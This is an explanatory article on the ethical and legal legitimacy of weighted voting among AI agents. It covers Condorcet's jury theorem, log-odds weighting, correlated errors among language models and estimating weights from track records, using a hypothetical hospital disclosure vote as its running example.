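# Unequal votes among AI agents: ethical and legal legitimacy

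## What weighted machine voting is and what legitimacy means

In weighted machine voting, a group of AI systems settles a question by casting votes that do not all count equally. Each voter, called an agent, is usually a large language model with its own instructions. Each agent picks an option, and a program multiplies its vote by a number called the agent's weight. The option with enough weight behind it wins. Researchers have tried such votes mainly on questions with checkable answers, such as which diagnosis fits a set of symptoms. The same method can settle ethical questions, but accuracy is then only part of the problem, because the people who live with the decision may ask why they should accept it. Philosophers and lawyers discuss that question under the name of legitimacy.

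### How a weighted vote works

Suppose five agents choose between options A and B, with weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The two heaviest agents vote for A and the other three for B. If every agent had one vote, B would win three to two. With the weights, A wins with 5 of the 8 units. Under this weighted majority rule, the option whose supporters hold more than half of the total weight wins.

The quota is the total weight a proposal needs to pass. Here anything above 4 is enough. If the quota were 6, A would fail even though it leads, and somebody must have decided beforehand what happens when nothing passes. The quota is a separate choice from the weights, and it can undo their effect. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026) suggests that a 3–2 majority may be enough for low-stakes decisions but not for high-stakes ones, and raises the possibility of thresholds that depend on the stakes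 or on whether the group can reverse its decision.

Weighted voting takes a few lines of code. For a choice between two answers, the procedure in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) counts one answer as +1 and the other as −1, adds the votes and uses the sign of the total to pick the winner. Its weighted version first multiplies each vote by the agent's log-odds, a number that grows with the agent's chance of being right. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives a formula for any number of answers, in which an answer's score is the total weight of the agents that gave it and the highest score wins. These weights can be negative, so support from a sufficiently weak agent counts against an answer. Weighting can only select among answers that some agent gave, so it can't recover the best option if every agent overlooks it.

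In *Voting-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, one agent runs the vote. It drafts a response, offers the other agents a set of suggested changes, collects their votes and revises the draft. CSIRO mentions two ways of being fair to the agents, counting their votes equally or weighting them by role, and warns that some agents may end up with most of the decision rights. Other systems have no separate count. In the defence described in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the agents' instructions include trust weights between 0 and 1. An agent's weight rises when it is correct and falls when it is wrong, and all agents are instructed to follow the most trusted agents, "not democratic majority". The weights therefore affect how much notice each agent takes of the others during the discussion.

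### From a 2016 proposal to groups of language models

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) was an early proposal for bringing ethics into decisions that people and machines make together, for instance in health care. The usual method was preference aggregation, in which everyone states preferences over the outcomes and a rule picks the outcome that satisfies them best. Greene and colleagues objected that preferences alone may lead to an outcome that follows no ethical principle. They wanted to replace the method with a "fusion" of preferences, values and principles, in which some principles would act as hard constraints. They left open whether an ethical principle could enter the vote as the preferences of an added dummy agent or needed separate treatment.

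The idea of weighting came from neuroscience. When asked whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, people seem to make two judgments, one from a rule (do not kill) and one from a calculation (save the most lives), and another brain process determines which one they trust. Greene and colleagues suggested dividing these roles among agents. Some would apply simple rules, others would make limited cost-benefit calculations, and "a weighting" of their evaluations would determine what the group does. In their short vision paper, they described no working system and did not say who should set the weights.

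The review *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a voting system that learned models of people's preferences from the Moral Machine, an online survey about accidents with self-driving cars. By 2025 the voters were language models. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges moral scores from several models into a consensus, using an estimate of how reliable each model is. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and then in discussions of two or three. When the dilemma was whether to harm one person directly for the greater benefit of others, all six found the violation more acceptable in a group than alone. Agents that talk before they vote may therefore vote differently than they would alone, and reweighting their votes does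 little to offset a shift they all share.

### A hospital vote

In a hypothetical case, a patient has received a diagnosis and wants it kept private. The family asks what is wrong, and the hospital asks five agents whether to tell them. Two of the agents have a competence of 0.9, meaning that on questions with a right answer, each picks it nine times in ten. The other three have a competence of 0.6.

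Research systems already come fairly close to this. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) describes three councils of four language models each that produced joint answers to 100 invented eye cases. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), specialist agents vote on clinical predictions. The paper warns that the system is not validated for autonomous clinical decisions and that any deployment would need regulatory approval and physician oversight.

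If the two stronger agents vote to keep the diagnosis private and the three weaker ones vote to tell the family, the outcome depends on the weights. The family learns the diagnosis if all votes count equally, but not if the weights favour the stronger agents enough.

The figures 0.9 and 0.6 make sense only if there is a right option to pick. A diagnosis has one, and a later test may reveal it. For now, the disclosure question is assumed to have one too. Much depends on this assumption, which will be tested later.

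### What an agent's vote can be

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, some options are better than others regardless of what the voters prefer, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which options are better. In the second, the voters simply have different preferences, and the vote is meant to find a good compromise. An AI agent's vote can fit either view, as an estimate of the right answer or as a stand-in for people's preferences. More speculatively, the vote may be a claim of the agent's own.

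When a vote is used to estimate the correct answer, the weights need to be justified by evidence of the voters' accuracy. Conitzer and Sandholm's results assume that voters err independently and are all equally likely to be right. This argument no longer supports counting votes equally if accuracy may differ between voters. If errors may be correlated, any voting rule is the best estimator under some model of the errors, so claiming that a rule finds the truth is meaningless without specifying that model.

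Agents that stand in for people need to be weighted on a different basis. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) looks at language-model agents that play the roles of different stakeholders in running health care. In the hospital, one agent might speak for the patient, another for the family and a third for the nurses. Each agent's weight should then depend on whom it represents, how much those people stand to lose, and how faithfully it represents them, not on its record in diagnosis. Agents may not represent people faithfully. One example CSIRO lists is a comparison on 24 urban projects in which agents running on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 (both old models by now) tended towards uniform choices, while the human voters differed.

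The idea that an agent might vote in its own right has less support. CSIRO describes giving agents one vote each so that their "rights are equal", though this may only mean even-handed design. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises the question of what legal status an AI agent has if it votes, submits proposals and holds assets in a blockchain-based organisation. If an agent did have interests that count, its voting weight would have to depend on its moral standing. Greater competence would not obviously raise that standing, since a good surgeon's interests matter no more than a bad surgeon's.

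These justifications do not transfer from one role to another. If an agent earned its weight by diagnosing well and now votes on the family's behalf, that weight measures nothing about the family.

A related confusion concerns what the system is adding up. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three operations:

- Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of one option into an overall evaluation. For telling the family, these might include the breach of privacy and the family's chance to prepare.
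- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and moral theories, multiplying each by its probability.
- Social aggregation (they also call it choice aggregation) turns the differing views of many people into one collective choice.

In their notation, the uncertainty-weighted value of an option *a* is the sum of Pr(*c*, *v*) × *v*(*a*, *c*), where *c* runs over the possible situations and *v* over the moral theories. Suppose the facts are clear, and the hospital has a credence of 0.75 in a theory that scores telling the family at −2 and a credence of 0.25 in one that scores it at +4. Telling the family then has a value of 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, so silence is better if it scores zero on both theories. This also assumes that the two theories use a common scale, which is a strong assumption. The 0.75 here is a degree of belief, whereas a weight in value aggregation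 would express how much privacy matters, and a weight in social aggregation how much say a person gets. We can't tell which of these an agent's weight represents from the number alone.

Baum and Slavkovik mainly argue that social aggregation cannot replace moral reasoning. Designers turn to it because no moral theory commands agreement, but they still have to decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and which procedure to use, and these are moral decisions too. In their view, aggregation moves the moral problem, often to somewhere harder to see. Moving it still seems worthwhile if people find it easier to agree on a procedure than on morality, and Baum and Slavkovik do not reject social aggregation. They ask for its assumptions to be explicit and open to revision.

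Baum and Slavkovik doubt that anonymity, the condition that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, is always desirable in moral matters, because who somebody is can be morally relevant. Unequal weights break anonymity, so this doubt weakens one objection to them. But Baum and Slavkovik also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that certain individuals should be decisive over particular issues. In the hospital case, a patient's own diagnosis looks like such an issue. If it is, holding a vote on it is a mistake, however the votes are weighted.

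### Legitimacy, acceptance and legal validity

A decision is legitimate if it is rightly binding on the people it affects, or rightly enforceable against them. The definition allows either because philosophers disagree about whether legitimate authority creates a duty to obey. Many hold that it does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also reports views on which an authority may be entitled to issue commands that nobody is obliged to follow. For John Rawls, legitimacy is a weaker demand than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Philosophers developed these ideas mostly for states, so applying them to a hospital's software requires some argument.

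Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is whether people actually accept a decision or procedure as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean a belief that people hold about those who rule them. An observer can report such a belief without sharing it, as *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020) points out. Legal validity, finally, depends on whether the decision accords with the law's own norms. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), the legal scholar Richard Fallon drew the same three-way distinction, using the terms moral, sociological and legal legitimacy.

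A decision can have any one of these properties without the other two. In 1962 Colorado voters approved, by 305,700 to 172,725, an amendment that let counties with about a third of the population elect a majority of the state senate. It carried every county, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted in *Lisco v. Love* (1963). The U.S. Supreme Court struck the scheme down in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964), holding that a majority cannot vote away a citizen's right to an equally weighted vote. So the scheme had acceptance without legal validity, and anyone who thinks people have a moral right to an equal vote will say it lacked legitimacy too. The Court doubted, however, that the voters had made a clear choice, because the rival amendment would largely have kept an unpopular system in which each Denver voter had to choose eight senators and 17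 representatives.

Kosovo is the standard example of legitimacy without legality. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, in a passage reproduced by Balkan Witness, judged NATO's air campaign "illegal but legitimate." It considered the campaign illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The campaign also lacked general acceptance, since Russia was committed to vetoing any enforcement action. The verdict is open to dispute, but it is not a contradiction.

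A vote among agents can also be legal without being publicly accepted or morally justified. For example, a statute could let hospitals hand disclosure decisions to a vendor's agents without notifying patients or allowing appeals. Courts might uphold the statute even though patients and nurses think it outrageous, with good reason.

The three kinds of legitimacy are less independent in the long run. According to Fallon, as Metzger (2020) explains in *Considering Legitimacy*, the U.S. Constitution counts as law because nearly everyone still accepts it as law, and whether the Supreme Court acts with moral legitimacy normally depends on whether it acts lawfully. If all of a hospital's patients rejected its voting system, the system's legal basis might also weaken over time.

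### Procedure and results

A defender of the hospital vote can point to its results, arguing that the weighted vote gets the answer right more often than the alternatives. The defender can also point to the procedure, arguing that the hospital reached the decision fairly, whatever the answer was. For example, patients and staff might have agreed on the weights beforehand, and the patient might have had a hearing and been able to appeal.

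Political philosophers are divided in the same way. Pure proceduralists hold that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes out of a suitably fair process, whatever its quality. Instrumentalists look only at the quality of outcomes, and some conclude that giving up political equality does not reduce legitimacy if outcomes improve. Mixed views require something of both. The philosopher David Estlund asks proceduralists why people should bother to vote, since flipping a coin is also fair. They reply that democracy has its own kind of fairness, because it publicly treats people as equals or keeps some from being subordinate to others. The hospital cannot use that reply as it stands, because its five agents do not have equal votes, and even if they did, equality among them would not be equality among the people their decision affects.

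The more natural defence of unequal weights seems to be that they produce better results, and a principle from the philosopher Joseph Raz fits this defence. On his view, one party has authority over another if the other is likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following the first's directives than by judging for themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* notes that a method can be justified without having authority, since it may be the best one available while nobody has a duty to obey it. Showing that weights make the five agents more accurate would be a start, but it would not yet show that the patient must accept their decision. One can calculate how much accuracy the weights add.

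## Competence: the case for giving better judges more weight

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for majority voting favours equal votes. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is right. Every voter has the same competence, meaning the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and the voters err independently. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it.

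For an odd number *N* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*N*, *h*) × *p*ʰ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed over every *h* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*.

Here *h* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick them. Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* shows that when voters have a competence of only 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters, 84% with 23 and 98% with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come out true.

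Some philosophers defend democracy on the grounds that equal votes tend to find the right answer. Mulligan objects that they have overlooked the argument's assumption that voters are equally competent. If three voters have a 10%, 60% and 70% chance of being right, the majority is right only 47% of the time, even though the middle voter is right more than half the time. When competence varies, equal voting is the most accurate rule only in special cases.

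The hospital's five agents are not one of those cases. Their competences (0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6) come from an example by the political scientist Bernard Grofman. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that this example prompted the mathematician Lloyd Shapley to look for the best possible rule. All five agents with equal votes are right 87.7% of the time, while one of the stronger agents alone is right 90% of the time. The hospital would therefore do better to use just one of the stronger agents than to give all five equal votes, but that would waste what the other four know.

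### Deriving the weights from Bayes' rule

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule, which has a short proof, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman found it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics.

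Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, so the odds on A are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing it if A is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is right. Here the evidence is a vote. An agent with competence *p* votes for A with probability *p* if A is right, and with probability 1 − *p* if B is right. Its vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its vote for B divides them by the same number. That number is 9 for an agent with competence 0.9 and 1.5 for an agent with competence 0.6.

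If the agents err independently, their votes are separate pieces of evidence and the ratios simply multiply:

odds on A = (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over A's supporters) ÷ (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over B's supporters).

Taking natural logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds on A) = (sum of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over A's supporters) − (sum of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over B's supporters).

A is more likely to be right than B exactly when this difference is positive, that is, when A's supporters have the larger total. Choosing the option with the larger total is a weighted majority rule in which each agent's weight is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Since this rule picks the more probable option for every pattern of votes, no other rule, weighted or not, can be right more often.

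The log-odds weights are ln 9 = 2.197 for each stronger agent and ln 1.5 = 0.405 for each weaker one. (Shapley and Grofman print 0.954 and 0.176, which are the same weights in base-10 logarithms.) Two stronger agents who agree have 4.394 between them, against at most 1.216 for the other three, so they always win. If they disagree, they cancel out and the majority of the weaker three decides. That majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The full sum looks like this:

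| Stronger agents who are right | Probability | Group is right with equal votes | Group is right with log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.936 | 1 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Overall | | **0.877** | **0.927** |

With equal votes, the group's overall accuracy is 0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.877. With log-odds weights, it is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927. Weighted voting is 5 percentage points more accurate than equal voting and 2.7 points more accurate than the best single agent. The weaker agents help by breaking ties when the stronger ones disagree.

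In the vote described earlier, the two stronger agents favored silence and the three weaker ones opposed it. The odds that silence is right are 81 ÷ 3.375, or 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%.

The calculation also gives the probability that a particular majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that if all voters have the same competence *p*, this probability depends only on the margin, and a majority that is ahead by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ). Fourteen advisers with a competence of 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

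### How much the weights change

In Mulligan's example, a patient called Jones must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save him. He asks four interns, who are each right with probability 0.6, and a specialist, who is right with probability 0.75. Jones has a 73.4% chance of surviving if he gives each doctor one vote, and 75% if he follows the specialist alone. The best rule weights each vote by the doctor's log-odds of being right, which are 0.405 for each intern and 1.099 for the specialist. Jones then follows the specialist unless all four interns choose the other treatment, and his chance of surviving rises to 76.3%.

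The improvement over trusting the specialist alone is 1.3 points. That matters when Jones's life is at stake, but it is a small gain from consulting four more people. Grofman and colleagues also suspected, from work then in progress, that optimal weights improve little on simple majority rule in large groups. The case for weighting is stronger for small panels with large differences in competence, like the hospital's.

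An agent's log-odds weight depends only on its own competence, so the weight stays the same from one group to another. The agent's influence can still change, because it also depends on the other members' weights. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The third has more weight than the other two together, so the best rule lets that voter decide alone. If the first voter's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes one vote each, although the other two voters are as competent as before.

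### What the theorem needs

The derivation assumed that the competences were known, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and the estimates may be wrong. The hospital has some room for error because quite different weights can produce the same decisions. As long as all weights are positive and a stronger agent has more than one and a half times the weight of a weaker one, the two stronger agents win when they agree, and the majority of the weaker ones decides when they don't. Weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 therefore do exactly as well as the log-odds.

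The derivation also assumed even odds before the vote. If the hospital already has good reason to think that silence is right with a probability of 0.9, perhaps because silence is usually right for patients who have asked for privacy, it should add 2.197 to the total for silence. Its prior opinion then counts as much as a vote from a sixth agent with a competence of 0.9. This addition is sound only if the agents' votes don't already reflect the same reason.

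Finally, the rule minimises the number of errors, which is the right aim only if both kinds of error are equally bad. A hospital that wrongly stays silent can still tell the family tomorrow, but it can't take back a disclosure. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (2006) shows that when one error is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the threshold changes. If wrongly telling the family is *c* times as bad as wrongly staying silent, the total weight for telling must exceed the total weight for silence by more than ln *c*.

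Suppose *c* is 5. The required lead is then ln 5 = 1.609, which raises the quota for telling the family from half of the total weight, 2.805, to 3.610. The two stronger agents have a combined weight of 4.394, which meets the quota. One stronger agent and all three weaker ones have only 3.413, which doesn't. The hospital should therefore tell the family only if both stronger agents vote to do so, and the weaker agents no longer affect the outcome, although their weights haven't changed.

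### Negative weights and other kinds of input

An agent that is right half the time has log-odds of zero, so its vote has no effect. Below a competence of 0.5 the log-odds are negative, and a vote for A becomes evidence for B. In the group with competences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the first voter has a weight of −2.197, which outweighs the other two combined. The best rule is therefore to do the opposite of what the first voter recommends, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 47% for majority rule.

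Mulligan accepts negative weights for voters who score below chance, since a voter who is reliably wrong is as useful for accuracy as one who is reliably right. But an AI agent may score below chance for a trivial reason, such as misreading the format of the options, and an update may fix the fault overnight. The negative weight would then count against its correct answers. Reversing a vote also makes sense only if the vote is evidence about the right answer. If an agent spoke for a patient's family, a hospital that reversed its vote would be doing the opposite of what the family asked for.

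Dietrich's main aim was to derive the weights from a weaker principle, which he calls Epistemic Monotonicity. Under this principle, a group that chooses A after one set of votes must also choose A after any set of votes that makes A more likely to be right. People can accept this even if they disagree about the prior odds or how bad each error is. If the voters err independently, the principle alone requires log-odds weights, and only the threshold remains open.

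Dietrich's version can weigh any message from an agent, including an abstention or a statement such as "I am rather sure". The weight is ln(p/q), where p is the probability of the message if A is right and q is its probability if B is right. The formula also handles biased agents. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of the cases in which the family should know, but only 60% of those in which it should not. Its vote for telling is worth ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.865, and its vote for silence is worth ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.485. The vote for silence is stronger evidence because the agent rarely recommends silence when the family should know.

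Agents can also report probabilities. If an agent reports a probability *x* that A is right, and the prior odds are even, the weight of its report is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and nobody needs to know the agent's competence. An agent that is usually excellent but reports 0.55 on a confusing case contributes only 0.2. This weighting requires the agent to be calibrated. For example, A must be right in 80% of the cases in which the agent reports 0.8. Dietrich calls independence and calibration "two tough assumptions".

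### Copies and shared errors

Independence is the assumption that groups of AI agents are most likely to violate, because it is easy to run the same model several times. Suppose the hospital's three weaker agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer. With equal votes they always win, so the group is right only 60% of the time. With log-odds weights the two stronger agents still win when they agree, and the copies break the tie when they don't, so the group's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.918. Copying therefore lowers accuracy by nearly 28 percentage points under equal voting, but by less than one point under log-odds voting.

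Log-odds weights don't always protect a group so well. If one 0.9 agent faces six copies of a 0.6 agent, the copies have a combined weight of 2.433 against 2.197, so they win every vote and the group is right 60% of the time instead of 90%. Dependence can also make the group overconfident without changing its decision. If the hospital's two stronger agents were copies of each other and the three weaker ones were independent, the vote for silence would still be the best choice, but its probability of being right would be 73%, while the formula would still give 96%.

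Agents can make the same errors without being copies or even communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring independence from a secret ballot, because voters may share evidence, concepts or methods. If all five hospital agents read the same patient file and the file is wrong, they may all make the same mistake. Even if we account for such common causes by assessing the agents' accuracy on a particular file, each agent may do worse than a coin toss when that file is misleading. The jury theorem then implies that adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

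A little deference does similar damage. Grofman and colleagues consider voters with a competence of 0.6, each of whom copies an opinion leader with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. A large group is therefore only about as accurate as its leader. The best weights allow for this by giving each vote after the leader's a weight of 0.268 instead of 0.405 when the bloc is unanimous.

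To handle dependence in general, Shapley and Grofman recommend sorting voters into blocs that are independent of one another, though voters within a bloc may err together. Each bloc reaches its own decision by whatever rule suits it best, then votes as a single member, weighted by the log-odds of its own competence. Three copies would count as one agent with a weight of 0.405. In one of their examples, nine equally competent voters fall into three districts of three. When each voter's competence is 0.6, a simple majority is right 88.6% of the time, and a majority of district majorities is right 90.5%.

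They also describe a case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the others is right with a probability of 0.9. A unanimous vote must include the voter who is wrong, so the group should reject it, but should follow a two-to-one majority. No set of weights can express that rule. Dependence can therefore change the best form of voting as well as the best weights.

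### How independent language models are

Language models make the same errors more often than the theorem assumes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) to accept or reject short factual claims. Half of the claims were true, and the other half contained an altered number or a replaced name. The average correlation between the models' failures to detect these changes was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names, where independent errors would give about zero.

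Unanimous mistakes were also much more common than they would be if the models erred independently. Among false claims that a stronger model could identify as false, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers, 3.13 times the expected rate. They unanimously accepted only 3.1% of those with altered names, but that was 18.13 times the expected rate. A system that calls in a human only when its agents disagree can't catch these errors, because the agents agree.

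Giving the same models a trusted reference text for each claim removed the unanimous errors in both sets. In another test, on 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three models accepted fell from 10 to zero, although some correlation between their errors remained. Zhou and Lin tested short factual claims, which are very different from questions about disclosure, and they offer no guarantee that a panel is safe. Still, better evidence was the remedy that worked, and an ethical question may have no comparable reference text.

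Larger and more varied panels also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of effectively independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), where *k* is the number of voters, gives 2.18 for this panel. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

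Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy. Across four datasets, this and another established method closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. However, "correct" meant the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with people. The result also makes Shapley and Grofman's blocs harder to use, because sorting models by developer would be the obvious way to form them, and Kohli's judges from different developers erred together.

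The most extreme figure comes from finance, where *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models that predicted share prices. Together, their votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

Adding more agents can't make up for this. In a model from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, each agent's error comes partly from a hidden factor that all agents share. If this factor has a correlation of 0.4 and each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right only about 66% of the time even with unlimited agents, whereas Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent errors, would give certainty.

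### More than two options

Many questions have more than two possible answers. The hospital might tell the family everything, tell them only how serious the illness is, ask the patient again or stay silent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such cases with a rule called Optimal Weight. For *K* options, an agent's weight is ln((*K* − 1) × *p*/(1 − *p*)), and the option with the highest total wins. With two options, the weight is the ordinary log-odds.

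The extra factor reflects how hard it is to be right by luck. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so a competence of 0.6 is a much better record than with two. A 0.9 agent now gets a weight of 3.296 and a 0.6 agent gets 1.504, so the stronger agent has 2.2 times the weight of the weaker one, down from 5.4 times with two options. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate if the agents err independently and, after a random shuffle of the labels, each wrong option is equally likely. The rule also beats the best single agent unless that agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

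They tested the method on four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. They wanted it to work without an answer key, so they estimated each model's accuracy from how the models' answers agreed.

| Task | Optimal Weight | Equal votes | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is better (UltraFeedback) | 73.66% | 72.21% | 73.14% |
| Four-option exam questions (MMLU) | 90.37% | 89.32% | 91.02% |
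| Which women will drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.78% | 85.24% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat equal votes on all three tasks, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, it raised accuracy from 17.23% to 24.79%, a large gain, though about three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The best single model scored highest on the exam questions overall, but Ai and colleagues don't count it as a fair competitor because identifying it requires the correct answers. That is reasonable for their purpose. However, a hospital that has tested its agents well enough to weight them also knows which one is best, and should check whether the vote does better than that agent alone.

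Adding a weaker model from each developer, which raised the total from four to eight, made the weighted vote less accurate on every task. This could not happen if the models' competences were known and their errors were independent, because the best rule can always give no weight to a voter who adds nothing. Probably the estimated weights were inaccurate, related models shared errors, or both.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

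The theorem supports using log-odds weights rather than equal votes when a question has a right answer, the agents' competences are known, their errors are independent, and the only goal is to be right. People who defend equal votes on the grounds that majorities tend to be right can't easily reject this conclusion, because their argument relies on the same mathematics. They need another reason for equality, such as fairness.

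But the theorem assumes that only being right matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems set aside participation rights and democratic legitimacy from the start. Mulligan proposes weighted votes for citizens, but he says that he does not discuss whether such a system would be just and that he has "frankly" no idea whether it would produce better results in practice.

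Even the most accurate rule depends on someone deciding how much worse it is to wrongly tell the family than to wrongly stay silent, which accuracy alone can't settle. That decision may determine whether the weaker agents' votes can affect the outcome at all. The patient has a much better claim than any agent to make it, because the patient bears most of the harm of a wrongful disclosure.

An average also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. A rule that is right 92.7% of the time is wrong for 73 patients in every thousand, and most of these could be patients with unusual families, whose situations all five agents misunderstand. Such patients could accept every step of the derivation and still object to the hospital's use of the rule. Accuracy is a reason to consult the agents, but it doesn't replace consent, which even a surgeon with an excellent record needs before operating.

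## Track record: estimating weights from past answers

The log-odds rule requires each agent's competence, which the hospital doesn't know, so the hospital uses the reliability score as an estimate. Most groups of language models don't need such an estimate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems settle on an answer by majority vote, by appointing a judge or by waiting for consensus. A designer who wants weights can get them from tests with known answers, errors as they are discovered, patterns of agreement, or the agents' stated confidence.

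### Scoring against known answers

The hospital gives each agent *n* questions with known answers and counts the number *k* that the agent gets right. The score is *k*/*n*, and the weight is the log-odds of the score. An agent with 90 right answers out of 100 gets a weight of 2.197.

Short tests are unreliable. If an agent is right 60% of the time, its score is typically off by about 5 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, but by about 15 on a test of ten. An agent that gets all ten right has a score of 1 and an infinite weight, so no other vote would count. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to every record. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, with a weight of 2.398.

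A longer test doesn't help if it differs from the job. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) cites a model that Montbroussous and Monziols studied in 2024. The model scored 97.4% on hand-labelled test data, but it correctly classified only 41.4% of spending in unlabelled data from discount shops.

The hospital may also trust the order of its scores but not the scores themselves. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues offer a rule for this case in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked By Accuracy*. It assumes that the agents err independently and that none is worse than a coin toss. The hospital lists the votes from the most accurate agent to the least, keeps a running count down the list, and notes the largest lead each option reaches. The option with the larger lead wins. In the hospital vote, silence leads by two after the two stronger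 agents' votes are counted, and telling the family never leads by more than one, so silence wins. If the hospital ranks equally accurate agents in any order and breaks ties with a coin toss, this rule is right 92.0% of the time, less than a percentage point below the log-odds rule.

### What one wrong score costs

Suppose the hospital mistakenly scores one of its 0.6 agents at 0.99. That agent's weight becomes ln 99 = 4.595, more than the two stronger agents have together (4.394), and it now loses only when all four others oppose it. The group is right if this agent is right and the others are not all wrong, or if this agent is wrong and the others are all right:

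0.6 × (1 − 0.1² × 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.9² × 0.6²) = 0.599 + 0.117 = 0.716.

Accuracy falls from 92.7% to 71.6%. Equal votes, which need no scores at all, would give 87.7%.

The loss comes in steps, because a wrong weight does no harm until it changes who wins.

| Score given to the 0.6 agent | What the agent can now do | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.69 | Nothing new | 92.7% |
| 0.70 to 0.97 | Decide alone whenever the stronger agents disagree | 91.8% |
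| 0.975 to 0.985 | Also overrule both stronger agents with the support of both weaker ones | 86.8% |
| 0.99 | Also overrule both stronger agents with the support of one weaker one | 71.6% |
| 0.995 or more | Decide every case alone | 60.0% |

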